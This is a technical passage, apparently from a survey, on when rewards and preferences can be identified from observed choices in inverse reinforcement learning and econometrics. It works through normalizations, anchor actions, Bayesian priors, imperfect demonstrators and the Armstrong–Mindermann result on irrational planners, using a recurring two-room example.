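So far the analyst has had to use whatever variation the data contained. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the analyst design the environments. They assume that the agent never errs and that its reward depends only on the state. They separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the units of the reward, from ambiguity that remains only because the analyst has run too few experiments.

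If the analyst can make any action lead anywhere, a few experiments are enough:

1. Pair up the states, and in each pair let the agent either stay or switch to the other state. Its choice shows which of the two it likes at least as much. Repeating this among the winners finds the best state, and a similar knockout finds the worst.
2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there for good and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state or the worst.
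3. Adjust the odds of each gamble until the agent is nearly indifferent.

Suppose there is a third room, C. If the agent prefers C to a 25 percent chance of B, but prefers a 50 percent chance of B to C, then the reward in C lies between a quarter and a half of the way from A's to B's. Each further gamble can halve that interval. Since the analyst can test all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. By our count, 100 states and a precision of 1 percent would take about 20 experiments.

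These experiments determine the reward only up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. With just the two rooms, they would show only which room is better, since the best and worst states set the scale. The analyst must also assume that the reward isn't zero everywhere, since no experiment can rule that out for an agent that never errs.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that few analysts have this much control. They also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always walks to spot *x* may also like another spot, *y*, but not enough to stop there. By adding walls that put *x* at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, the experimenter can see whether the agent goes to *y* instead, and so learn how much it values *y* relative to *x*.

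When each experiment takes a lot of resources, they recommend choosing the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining rewards, observing the agent, and repeating. They prove that this procedure rules out nearly as much as the best possible plan, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, one spot was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Every method limited to a single maze left an error of at least 5 in some spot's reward.

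### When other players are part of the conditions

In a game, other people's behaviour is one of the conditions, and it may not vary enough. Suppose a firm that enters a market earns 10 if its rival stays out and loses 10 if the rival enters. If the rival enters half the time, and the firm has to decide before it knows the rival's choice, entering earns it 0 on average. The firm then behaves exactly like one that earns 0 from entering whatever the rival does. If the rival starts entering 80 percent of the time, the first firm loses 6 on average by entering, while the firm whose payoff doesn't depend on the rival still earns 0.

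Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, prove that the analyst needs this kind of variation as well as the kind a locked door provides. Changing how today's actions affect tomorrow's market separates current profit from future value, but it can't separate payoffs that have the same average over the rival's actions. With *M* states, *B* possible rival actions and no restrictions on payoffs, the analyst needs at least

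$$\left\lceil \frac{MB - 1}{M - 1} \right\rceil$$

different rival policies and two different sets of transition probabilities. (The brackets mean rounding up.) With two states and two rival actions, that is three rival policies. Fewer are enough if the analyst can assume, for example, that only the number of active rivals matters.

Rival policies of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would meet the required number of policies but be almost useless because they are so close together. Liu and Lin show that if each rival affects the firm's payoff separately, making the differences between policies ten times smaller requires about 100 times as much data. If the effect depends on two rivals jointly, it requires about 10,000 times as much.

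US airlines are a discouraging example. On the 241 routes where American and Southwest both appear, Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the 2,204 route-quarters, so its presence varied little. Some of the payoff differences that depend on Southwest were technically identifiable, but the interval for the best-measured one was 52.7 logit units wide, compared with a range of 8.9 in the observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

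A player in the game can create the variation. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds with some noise, such as rangers planning patrols and poachers reacting to them. They construct a game in which a leader who never changes policy can't be sure of finding a good one, however long it observes the follower. They also give a method for the leader to choose informative policies as the game proceeds. The leader's remaining loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. As with Rolland and colleagues' transfer result, the leader needs to know the follower's reward only well enough to choose its own policy.

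### Small changes and changed preferences

The warning about similar policies applies outside games too. Suppose someone makes the door slightly stiff instead of locking it, so that one in a hundred attempts to leave A fails. This change also passes the rank check. But under the original reward, the agent would now try to leave A 71.0 percent of the time and stay in B 71.2 percent of the time, while under the shaped reward the figures would be 71.7 and 70.0 percent. Even if the analyst already knew the open-door behaviour exactly, ruling out the shaped reward at the usual 95 percent level would take roughly 4,000 visits to each room. With the door locked, seeing the agent not try the door once would almost be enough to rule it out.

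Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by comparing the largest singular value of the equations with the second smallest. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant.) Rolland and colleagues use the second-smallest value to judge how far to trust a rank computed from estimated transition probabilities. By their formula, the check is reliable if the errors in the transition matrices, measured by the spectral norm, are below about 0.08 for the locked door and about 0.0025 for the stiff door.

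A big change in conditions may also change the preferences. Liu and Lin require that payoffs, the discount factor and the distribution of private shocks all stay the same, and they note that differences between markets or years don't automatically qualify as useful variation. Suppose the analyst can't lock the original agent's door and instead observes another agent in a building where the door is already locked. The second agent enjoys rattling doors and tries the door 73 percent of the time. If the analyst combined the two records, they would conclude that the first agent is slightly better off starting in A than in B, when it is actually better off starting in B.

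Two conditions in the two rooms give four choice probabilities, but only three differences between rewards are unknown, so the remaining probability provides a partial check. If the original agent's preferences are the same in both conditions, it should stay in B about 96 percent of the time once the door is locked. A very different figure would mean that no single reward fits both records, but it wouldn't show whether the agent's preferences had changed or it hadn't noticed the lock.

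Rolland and colleagues suggest observing the same person before and after a change as an alternative to finding several agents. This avoids comparing different people, but it only works if a change happens. Danish car buyers, for example, have faced much the same tax for decades, so a real experiment would mean charging some of them a different one.

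## Fixing some coefficients in advance

Analysts can't always observe people under new conditions. For example, no government is likely to charge some Danes a different car tax just to learn their preferences. In such cases, analysts usually fix some of the unknown coefficients in advance and estimate the rest. A restriction such as "this coefficient equals zero" can mean two different things, even though it is written the same way in both cases.

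The traveller whose express is also the more comfortable train values the time saved and the extra comfort at 15 euros together. If the analyst sets the value of comfort to 0, her value of time comes out at 30 euros an hour. This is a normalization if the analyst uses "30 and 0" only as a convenient name for the many combinations that explain her choices equally well. If the analyst instead means that the traveller doesn't care about comfort, setting the value to 0 is a substantive restriction, which excludes all the other combinations and can be false.

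Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, makes the distinction precise. A model's assumptions divide its parameter settings into groups of equivalents, and a normalization picks exactly one member of each group. Gao proves that this never changes the identified set of any quantity. If a person's value of time could be anything from 0 to 30 euros before the analyst fixed the comfort coefficient at 0, it still can be afterwards. The single figure of 30 euros is only what her time would be worth if comfort were worth nothing.

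Whether a convention is harmless also depends on the rest of the model. Gao cites studies by Agostinelli and Wiswall and by Freyberger on how children's skills develop. Skill has no natural unit, so researchers often choose a new scale at each age. This is harmless if they allow any relationship between skills at one age and the next. But some popular formulas for that relationship already determine how the scales at different ages compare, so choosing a new scale each time adds an assumption that can bias the results.

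### Percentages depend on where zero is

Gao warns in particular against percentage changes in welfare, and compares them to percentage changes in temperature. A rise from 1 to 11 degrees Celsius is an increase of 1,000 percent in Celsius, 53 percent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 percent in Kelvin, because zero is a different temperature on each scale.

The zero point of utility is also arbitrary. Suppose the traveller's half hour is worth 15 euros, her noise scale is 5 euros, and the extra fare for the express falls from 20 euros to 10. If we set the value of the slow train at 0, the expected value of her choice between the two trains rises 319 percent, from 1.57 to 6.57 euros a morning. If we set it at 10 euros, the expected value rises 43 percent, from 11.57 to 16.57 euros. The gain is 5 euros in both cases. Gao shows that gains measured in money don't depend on the normalization in the standard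 logit model, but warns that they may depend on it in models where tastes vary from person to person.

### One known reward per state

When decisions unfold over time, econometricians usually fix the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in each state. This leaves as many unknown rewards as there are free choice probabilities. Kang explains how to compute the unknown rewards using a method from Hotz and Miller (1993).

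Let $a_s$ be the anchor action in state *s*. The logit formula implies that $V(s) = Q(s,a) - \sigma \ln \pi(a|s)$ for every action. Applying this to the anchor action and writing out its long-run value gives

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s') - \sigma \ln \pi(a_s|s).$$

The analyst knows everything here except the values *V*. There is one linear equation for each state, and because the discount factor is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The last term makes intuitive sense, since an agent that rarely takes the anchor action must have something better to do. Once the values are known, the other rewards follow:

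$$r(s,a) = V(s) + \sigma \ln \pi(a|s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Now apply this to the agent in the two rooms, who moves from A and stays in B 71.1 percent of the time. Suppose the analyst assumes that staying pays 0 in both rooms. An agent that stays remains in the same room, so we can solve each equation separately:

$$\begin{aligned} V(A) &= 0.9\,V(A) + 1.24, & \text{so } V(A) &= 12.41 \\ V(B) &= 0.9\,V(B) + 0.34, & \text{so } V(B) &= 3.41 \end{aligned}$$

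The reward for moving to B is then 12.41 − 0.34 − 0.9 × 3.41 = 9, and the reward for leaving B is 3.41 − 1.24 − 0.9 × 12.41 = −9. These are the shaped rewards from before. They fit the choices perfectly, but the agent's true rewards are 0 for moving to B and 1 for leaving it.

The analyst's only mistake was to assume that the payoff from staying in B is 0 when it is 1. For an agent that stays forever, this error recurs in every period, so the calculation multiplies it by 1/(1 − β), which is 10 here and would be 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

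If the analyst had been wrong by the same amount in both rooms, all the estimated rewards would be off by that amount, and every comparison between them would still be correct. So the analyst needs to know how the anchor's reward differs between states, but not its level. Kang's example of an anchor is replacing a bus's engine. By this reasoning, the analyst doesn't need to know what a new engine costs, as long as the cost doesn't depend on the old engine's mileage.

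Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust warn that it is far from innocuous. The disagreement is largely about how the reward will be used. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, point out that any anchor action with any assumed reward leads to the same policy. An arbitrary choice is therefore fine for someone who only wants a reward that reproduces the behaviour. Kang also writes that the anchor doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, but this seems true only of the behaviour it can represent. If the analyst sets the reward for staying to 0 in both rooms, the model can't represent an agent that enjoys being in B, and the analyst ends up with one that enjoys arriving there.

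Even when the fixed coefficients are correct, the remaining estimates can be imprecise. With 1,000 visits to each room, the standard error of the log odds of moving from A is about 0.07. If the analyst correctly assumes that the reward for staying is 0 in A and 1 in B, the standard error of the estimated reward for moving to B is about 0.55, because the calculation magnifies sampling errors.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

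Suppose the analyst instead assumes that the reward depends only on the room. Staying in A and moving from A then give the same reward, so the agent can prefer moving only because the reward in B is higher, and we found earlier that it is exactly 1 higher. Only the overall level of the rewards remains unknown, so setting the reward in A to 0 is now a harmless normalization, and it gives the original rewards.

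Setting the rewards in both rooms to 0 would not be harmless, because the noisy agent's choices rule it out.

The assumption that only the room matters can also conflict with the data, whereas an anchor fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability. If the agent moved from A 71 percent of the time but stayed in B only 60 percent of the time, no reward that depends only on the room would fit. Cao and colleagues give the general test. Such a reward exists if and only if a single set of state values *V* satisfies

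$$\sigma \ln \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \beta\,\bigl(\mathrm{E}[V(s')|s,a] - \mathrm{E}[V(s')|s,b]\bigr)$$

for every state and every pair of actions.

Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because an agent with the shaped rewards passes too. The analyst would wrongly conclude that that agent likes being in B.

If the assumption is true, it also makes the estimates more precise. With 1,000 visits to each room, the standard error of the difference between the two rooms' rewards is about 0.055, a tenth of the error we found with the anchor.

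Fu, Luo and Levine studied rewards of this kind in 2018. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's moves from a simulated agent's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward for the current state and a shaping term. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" were disabled. An agent trained with an earlier imitation method failed completely, while an agent trained with the new method's reward learned to crawl. But Kang points out that even a perfectly trained classifier learns only the logarithms of the expert's choice probabilities. Separating the reward from the shaping term depends on the assumptions.

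One of these assumptions is that each action has only one possible outcome. Another is that all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them. A change in the reward that leaves behaviour the same must come from a potential that is equal for all the states the agent could reach next, since otherwise the change would favour some actions. If all states are linked, the potential is the same everywhere, so the reward can change only by a constant. The two rooms are linked because the agent can reach both from A. The squares of the chessboard from earlier are not all linked, because the agent can reach only light squares from a dark one.

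Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely how much the actions must differ, and that links alone aren't enough when outcomes are random. Suppose there is a third room, C, and every room has two buttons. One button always takes the agent to B, and the other takes it to A or C with equal probability. All three rooms are linked. But if we add 0, 1 and 2 to the rewards in A, B and C, both buttons lead to an extra reward of 1 on average, so the agent behaves as before. Cao and colleagues prove that links are enough if, in every state, there are as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. This example doesn't meet that condition, because each room has three possible next states but only two buttons.

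Analysts can also assume that the reward stays the same over time in a problem with a known final period, as in the two-period version of the two rooms. The reward may then depend on the action as well as the state. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying such rewards when outcomes are certain. Roughly, the agent must be able to reach every state, and the lengths of its possible round trips must have no common factor above 1. The chessboard fails the second condition because every round trip takes an even number of moves.

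Cao and colleagues extended this result to random outcomes, again assuming enough different actions. They also show that if the agent can stay where it starts and can reach every other state within *d* moves, a problem lasting *d* + 1 periods is long enough. For the two rooms, that means two periods.

Rewards that depend only on the state may suit a robot that has to reach a certain place, but Rawat and Rust note that they rarely suit economic problems. The traveller's fare, for instance, depends on which train she takes.

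### Readers who can quit

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a defensible anchor. It studies serialized fiction using 15 months of reading and payment data from an online platform, and extends Fu and colleagues' method to rewards that depend on the action and the chapters' content and differ between groups of readers. In the software package econirl's version, readers decide in each period whether to read on, wait or leave for good.

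According to Rawat and Rust, the study assumes that quitting is worth 0 and that readers gain or lose nothing from the series afterwards. The value of reaching an episode, in units of noise, is then minus the natural logarithm of the share of readers who quit at that point. Suppose readers can only read or quit, 20 percent quit just before a weak episode, and 10 percent of those who remain quit just before the next one. Reaching the next episode is worth −ln 0.1 = 2.30, and reading the weak episode is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than quitting. With a discount factor of 0.9, what comes later contributes 0.9 × 2.30 = 2.07, so the weak episode itself is worth −0.69, and on average readers continue only because of what follows.

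A platform can use this distinction when it sets prices. Lee and colleagues found that two main groups of readers, those who pay to read at once and those who wait for free access, together account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. In their simulations, free access could increase a reader's later purchases. Rawat and Rust report that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free kept people reading and raised revenue.

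Quitting plausibly has the same value at every episode, since a reader who has quit no longer pays for the series or enjoys it. But the assumption could be wrong, because a reader who quits at a cliffhanger may keep wondering how it ends. If quitting there is really worth −1, the analyst will overestimate the reward for reading on from the cliffhanger by 1 and underestimate the reward for reading the episode before it by 0.9. This is much less serious than the same mistake about staying in a room, because a reader quits only once.

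### Choosing what to fix

An analyst should first look for facts beyond the observed choices, such as a price, a contract or what happens after somebody leaves. It is best to fix the reward for an action when that reward clearly doesn't vary between states, or varies by a known amount. Convenience is a poor reason to fix a reward. In the two-room example, staying put is the action whose reward depends on how much the agent likes the room, so its reward shouldn't be set to zero in both rooms just because that seems natural.

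Fixing a coefficient that might be zero is also a bad choice. Analysts often set the coefficient on price to 1 so that the other coefficients are in euros. If the traveller's employer pays her fares, price may hardly affect her choices, and values of time of 100 and 200 euros an hour could predict almost the same behaviour. If price has no effect at all, her value of time in euros doesn't exist. Gao recommends fixing the length of the coefficient vector instead, which works as long as at least one coefficient isn't zero.

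The analyst should then refit the model under a different defensible choice and compare the answers to the question of interest. The table does this for the two rooms, where the question is how often the agent would try to leave room A if the door were locked from that side. The third row assumes the analyst knows a policy whose average reward is zero in every state, a condition that Rawat and Rust credit to van der Laan and colleagues. Here that policy chooses each action half the time.

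| What the analyst assumes | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A | Tries the locked door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying pays 0 in both rooms | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 99.99% |
| Moving pays 0 in both rooms | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 61.6% |
| The two actions average 0 in each room | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 71.1% |
| Only the room matters, and A pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |

All four sets of rewards fit the open-door choices perfectly, but their predictions for the locked door range from 50 to 99.99 percent. An analyst who tried only the first assumption would see a perfect fit and a confident prediction, with no sign that either depended on arbitrarily setting a value to zero.

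Agreement between two fits is reassuring only if their assumptions really differ. If the analyst first assumes a reward of 0 for staying in either room and then a reward of 5, the predictions will always agree, because the second assumption only adds 5 to every reward.

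## Using partial knowledge of the decision maker's preferences

An analyst who can't fix any coefficient with confidence may still know, for example, how a person in the data balances two goals, that an investor dislikes risk, or that a demonstrator is competent but not perfect. Such facts can rule out parameter settings that observing more choices of the same kind never would.

### One person with known weights

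The two pairs of quadratic goals from earlier, $f_1$ and $f_2$ and the rival pair $g_1$ and $g_2$, have the same efficient set, so decisions alone can't distinguish them. Now suppose the analyst knows that one person weighs both goals equally, and sees her choose (1, 4/3). Equal weights on the first pair lead to exactly this decision. Equal weights on the second pair lead to

$$x_1 = \frac{36 - 45 \times 0.5}{12 - 5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.42, \qquad x_2 = \frac{30 - 30 \times 0.5}{6 + 5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.76.$$

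The second pair could explain her choice only if her weight on $g_1$ were 0.6, so the analyst can reject it.

Some other rivals still fit. The goals $1.1f_1 - 0.1f_2$ and $1.1f_2 - 0.1f_1$ also have the same efficient set, and they add up to $f_1 + f_2$, so someone who weighs them equally also chooses (1, 4/3). Observing a second person, whose weight on the first goal is known to be a quarter, would distinguish these rivals from the original goals, because she chooses (2.14, 2.80) under the original goals and (2.33, 3) under the rivals.

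The analyst also has to know the scale of each goal. Otherwise, multiplying $g_1$ by 1.5 makes the second pair fit the first person again. By our count, two people with different known weights are enough to rule out every rival made by mixing $f_1$ and $f_2$ if the scales are fixed, and three are enough if they aren't, as long as none of them chose (0, 0) or (3, 3). For the same reason, the three-goal experiment needed a third combination of weights in addition to the two it used.

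Dong and Zeng build this knowledge into the estimation. Normally, the analyst may match an observed decision $y_i$ to the best decision $x_k$ for any trial weight *k*. For an informed observation, the analyst lists a subset $K_i$ of trial weights that it may match. The loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{uninformed}} \min_k \lVert y_i - x_k\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i\ \text{informed}} \min_{k \in K_i} \lVert y_i - x_k\rVert^2\right],$$

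where λ is at least 1 and lets the informed observations count for more.

The person at (1, 4/3) adds nothing to this loss under the first pair and 0.36λ/*N* under the second. If she is one of 1,000 people and λ is 1, the difference is less than 0.0004. In Dong and Zeng's experiments on this problem, going from 21 to 41 trial weights changed the average prediction error by about 0.001, so approximation error could easily hide this difference. Setting λ to 100 would increase the difference to 0.036, but it would also make any mistake about her weights count 100 times as much.

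Sometimes the analyst can work out the weights from the decisions. Dong and Zeng point out that if only the coefficients of $x_2$ in $f_1$ and $f_2$ are unknown, their method would find the true values. This works because $x_1$ depends only on the weight and on coefficients the analyst already knows. Someone who chooses $x_1 = 1$ must have a weight of 0.5, and her $x_2$ of 4/3 implies that the two unknown coefficients add up to −8. Someone who chooses (1.8, 2.25) must have a weight of 1/3, which implies that the first coefficient plus twice the second is −18. The coefficients are therefore 2 and −10.

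### Vaguer knowledge

An analyst rarely knows a decision maker's exact weights. Dong and Zeng give the example of a risk-averse investor. The analyst would match this investor's decisions only to trial weights that put a lot of importance on risk, and would decide how much counts as "a lot".

Whether a bound on a weight helps depends on its direction. For the person at (1, 4/3), knowing that the weight on the first goal is at most a half rules out the second pair, just as knowing the exact weight would. Both pairs still fit if the analyst knows only that the weight is at least a half, or that it is between 0.4 and 0.6. So if the first goal were to avoid risk, learning that she was risk-averse would not help reject the second pair.

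Knowing the sign of a coefficient can decide between settings in which the sign differs, as in Lewbel's example of a quadratic equation with two roots, but it helps little here. The coefficient of $x_2$ is 2 in $f_1$ and 0 in $g_1$, so knowing that it is positive rules out $g_1$. It doesn't rule out a goal made of 90 percent $f_1$ and 10 percent $f_2$, which has a coefficient of 0.8 and gives the same efficient set as $f_1$ when paired with $f_2$.

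### Rewards that rarely change or have few ingredients

Analysts may also know something about the form of the reward. Shehab and colleagues (2025) study rewards that can change from one period to the next, which lets even more parameter settings fit the observed choices. They consider assuming either that the reward changes only a few times or that it combines a small number of unknown features.

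For the first, their algorithm starts in the final period and works backwards. It extends each stretch of time for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy, then starts a new stretch. They prove that the result has the fewest possible changes in reward and that the computing time grows polynomially, but they don't guarantee that the result is the true reward.

Suppose, for instance, that the agent in the two rooms lives for two periods. In the first, it earns 0.9 for moving to B or staying there and nothing otherwise. In the second, it earns nothing whatever it does. It chooses B 71 percent of the time in the first period and chooses at random in the second. A constant reward of 1 for being in B and 0 for being in A predicts exactly the same behaviour, so the algorithm would find no change in the reward, although there was one. The earlier grid experiments suited the algorithm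 better because their simulated rewards did change rarely.

For the second assumption, we can write each period's reward as a column of a matrix. The rank of the matrix is the number of features needed to build all the columns. Finding the compatible rewards with the lowest rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimize the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard approximation that doesn't always give the lowest rank.

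They tested this on a grid with two features, a home cell and a water cell, whose importance drifted over time. The recovered features closely resembled the true ones, but only after being aligned with them, which nobody can do with real data. They also ran a more useful test, which checked whether the reward predicted behaviour elsewhere. They learned the reward from the exact policy in an open grid, then applied it to one grid with added walls and another with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. Measured by log-likelihood, the predictions closed 94 percent of the gap between copying the old policy and knowing the true reward in the grid with walls, and 73 percent in the grid with sticky cells. Two older methods did worse than copying in the grid with walls.

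### Demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

Most IRL methods assume either a perfect agent or a particular kind of noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the analyst knows a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The analyst then rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would exceed their limit.

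Suppose the reward in the two rooms depends only on the room, is never negative, and adds up to 1 over the two rooms. A demonstrator starts in A and spends 60 percent of its discounted time in B, out of a possible 90 percent. The analyst knows that the demonstrator's average reward is at most 0.1 below the best possible. If B is the better room, the demonstrator loses 0.3 times the difference between the rooms, so the difference is at most 1/3. If A is better, it loses 0.6 times the difference, so the difference is at most 1/6. The reward in B is therefore between 0.42 and 0.67. A second demonstrator, which spends 80 percent of its time in B and gets an average reward at most 0.02 below the best possible, narrows the range to between 0.49 and 0.60.

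An imperfect demonstrator can thus reveal something a perfect one can't. If a fairly competent agent lingers in A, B can't be much better than A.

The conclusions are reliable only if the limits are correct. If the true reward in B were 0.8, the first demonstrator would fall 0.18 short, and a declared limit of 0.1 would exclude the true reward. The data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because some rewards always fit. Equal rewards in both rooms make every policy optimal, so they satisfy any limits.

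Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of rewards. They also give two conditions under which every reward in the set makes the truly best policy optimal or nearly optimal. The first requires that some mixture of the demonstrators behave almost like the best policy and that the limits on their shortfalls be small. The second doesn't require a good demonstrator, but every badly wrong reward must be excluded by some demonstrator's limit, and that limit must be close to the demonstrator's actual shortfall. This seems a lot to know about someone whose preferences the analyst is still trying to learn. Even then, the analyst faces all the ambiguity that would remain after observing a perfect agent.

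The paper selects the single reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be bad. In one experiment, 20 demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one shortcut. Under the learned reward, the shortfall of the truly best policy fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their mistakes.

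A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool and made errors with the others. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a near miss 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by how well the results perform. Limits tuned this way no longer come from knowledge about the demonstrators, and the analyst has to infer their errors as well as their preferences.

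### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, expresses partial knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over rewards. The analyst multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed choices under that reward, then rescales the results to get the posterior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the original choice model as the logit formula applied to the long-run values of an agent that never errs. In this model, the agent chooses noisily now but plans as though it will choose perfectly later.

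A prior lets the analyst use knowledge that is too uncertain for a strict limit, and the posterior shows how much uncertainty remains. But choices can't change the relative probability of two equivalent rewards. For rewards *r* and *r′* and data *D*,

$$\frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(r' \mid D)} = \frac{P(r)}{P(r')} \times \frac{P(D \mid r)}{P(D \mid r')},$$

and the last fraction is always 1 if the rewards are equivalent. If the analyst initially thinks that the original reward in the two rooms is three times as likely as the shaped one, it will still be three times as likely after a million visits.

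Suppose the prior for each of the four rewards is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With unlimited observations of the noisy agent, the most probable reward is −0.47 for staying in A, 0.02 for moving to B, 0.47 for staying in B and −0.02 for leaving B. The posterior gives a 95 percent probability that the agent would try a locked door in A between 31 and 86 percent of the time. More observations with the door open would not narrow this range. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the range would run from almost never to almost always.

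Even a flat prior can favour some policies over others before the analyst has seen any choices. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for the prior Ramachandran and Amir suggested, which gives equal probability to all rewards between −1 and 1. In the two-room example, with rewards for each action, a perfect agent would switch rooms every period under 29 percent of such rewards but always stay put under about 3 percent. Staying put in both rooms is best only if the two rewards for staying are almost equal, since otherwise the agent would move to the better room and remain there.

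Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that treat all policies equally, but each prior depends on the environment and may favour some policies in a different one. They use these priors only as a mathematical tool and don't claim that real rewards follow them.

### Choosing one reward without further evidence

Supposed knowledge about preferences can be false. An investor's stated attitude to risk may be wrong, or a reward assumed to be constant may change. Selecting one compatible reward because it is extreme, central or easy to find can't be wrong in this way, because it involves no claim about the person. As with fixed coefficients, the same formula can be used for either purpose. Preferring the reward with the fewest changes uses information if the analyst has reason to think that this agent's goals are stable, but it is only a tie-breaker if the analyst just wants a simple explanation.

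*Maximum margin* is Ng and Russell's rule of choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Suppose a perfect agent always moves from A and always stays in B, and its rewards must be between −1 and 1. If we add up the margins in the two rooms, the largest total comes from a reward of 1 for staying in B and −1 for everything else. This would mean that the agent dislikes moving to B as much as it dislikes staying in A, which nothing in its behaviour suggests. The rule helps a machine that has to copy the agent's behaviour, because small errors in the learned reward are less likely to change which action is best. Lazzati and Metelli consider it justified mainly for such imitation.

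*Maximum entropy* IRL assumes the noisy choice model and selects a reward that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. The data help distinguish between rewards that predict different probabilities, but equivalent rewards fit equally well, so the choice among them depends on how the computer searches. If the search adjusts the four rewards directly by following the slope of the likelihood, it ends at the compatible reward closest to where it started. The method predicts noisy behaviour well in the environment where the analyst observed it, because all the equivalent rewards give the same predictions there.

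The *centroid* is the average of the compatible rewards within some bounded region. For the noisy agent, every compatible reward is a shaped version of $\sigma \ln \pi(a|s)$, the log-probability reward from earlier. Lazzati and Metelli let the value of each state range equally far above and below zero, so the shaping averages to zero and the centroid is the log-probability reward, which Rawat and Rust call a "trivial estimator". For a perfect agent, the centroid after rescaling is 1 for the action the agent takes in each state it visits and 0 for the others.

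| How the analyst selects the reward | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A | Tries the locked door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, search starting from zero | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 62.2% |
| Maximum entropy, search starting from the shaped reward | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 99.99% |
| Centroid | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 71.1% |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |

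The centroid is useful when someone must choose a policy for a new environment and can't learn anything more about the preferences. Because expected reward is linear in the reward, the best policy for the centroid has the smallest average loss over all the rewards in the region. Lazzati and Metelli see this as a compromise between using any reward that fits and planning for the worst one. Computing the centroid requires only the choice probabilities, not the transition probabilities. In the original environment, planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward and free of the demonstrator's noise.

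In a new environment, though, the centroid reward mostly leads an agent to repeat the expert's old actions. Lazzati and Metelli took a grid where an expert had moved right for a few steps and stopped, and tested the reward after reversing the arrow keys. The agent tried to repeat the expert's key presses, although they now moved it the other way. This is sensible only if the expert cared about which keys it pressed rather than where it ended up.

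## When rationality, beliefs or patience are also unknown

The methods so far assume that the analyst largely knows the choice model. The agent in the two rooms, for example, has a noise scale of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and correct beliefs about the door. With real people, the analyst usually has to guess these too, and each guess allows new explanations of the same behaviour.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

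In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the extreme case where the analyst knows nothing about how a person turns preferences into choices. They call this rule a planner, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the policy, which depends on both the planner and the reward.

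Suppose an agent always moves from A and always stays in B. Each of these pairs explains its behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best action | 1 for being in B |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst action | −1 for being in B |
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Short-sighted: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action it was seen to take, 0 for the others |

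The indifferent planner fits any other reward just as well, so behaviour alone puts no limit on what the reward could be.

Locking the door, which eliminated potential shaping, doesn't help here, because in every environment an anti-rational agent with reward −*R* does exactly what a rational agent with reward *R* does. An analyst could therefore predict the agent perfectly everywhere and still not know which room it would be better off in. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, putting the agent in the wrong room permanently can reduce its reward by 2 in every period. Choosing the room by coin toss can still reduce it by 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, which Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If the reward could be anything, every policy has some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

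### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

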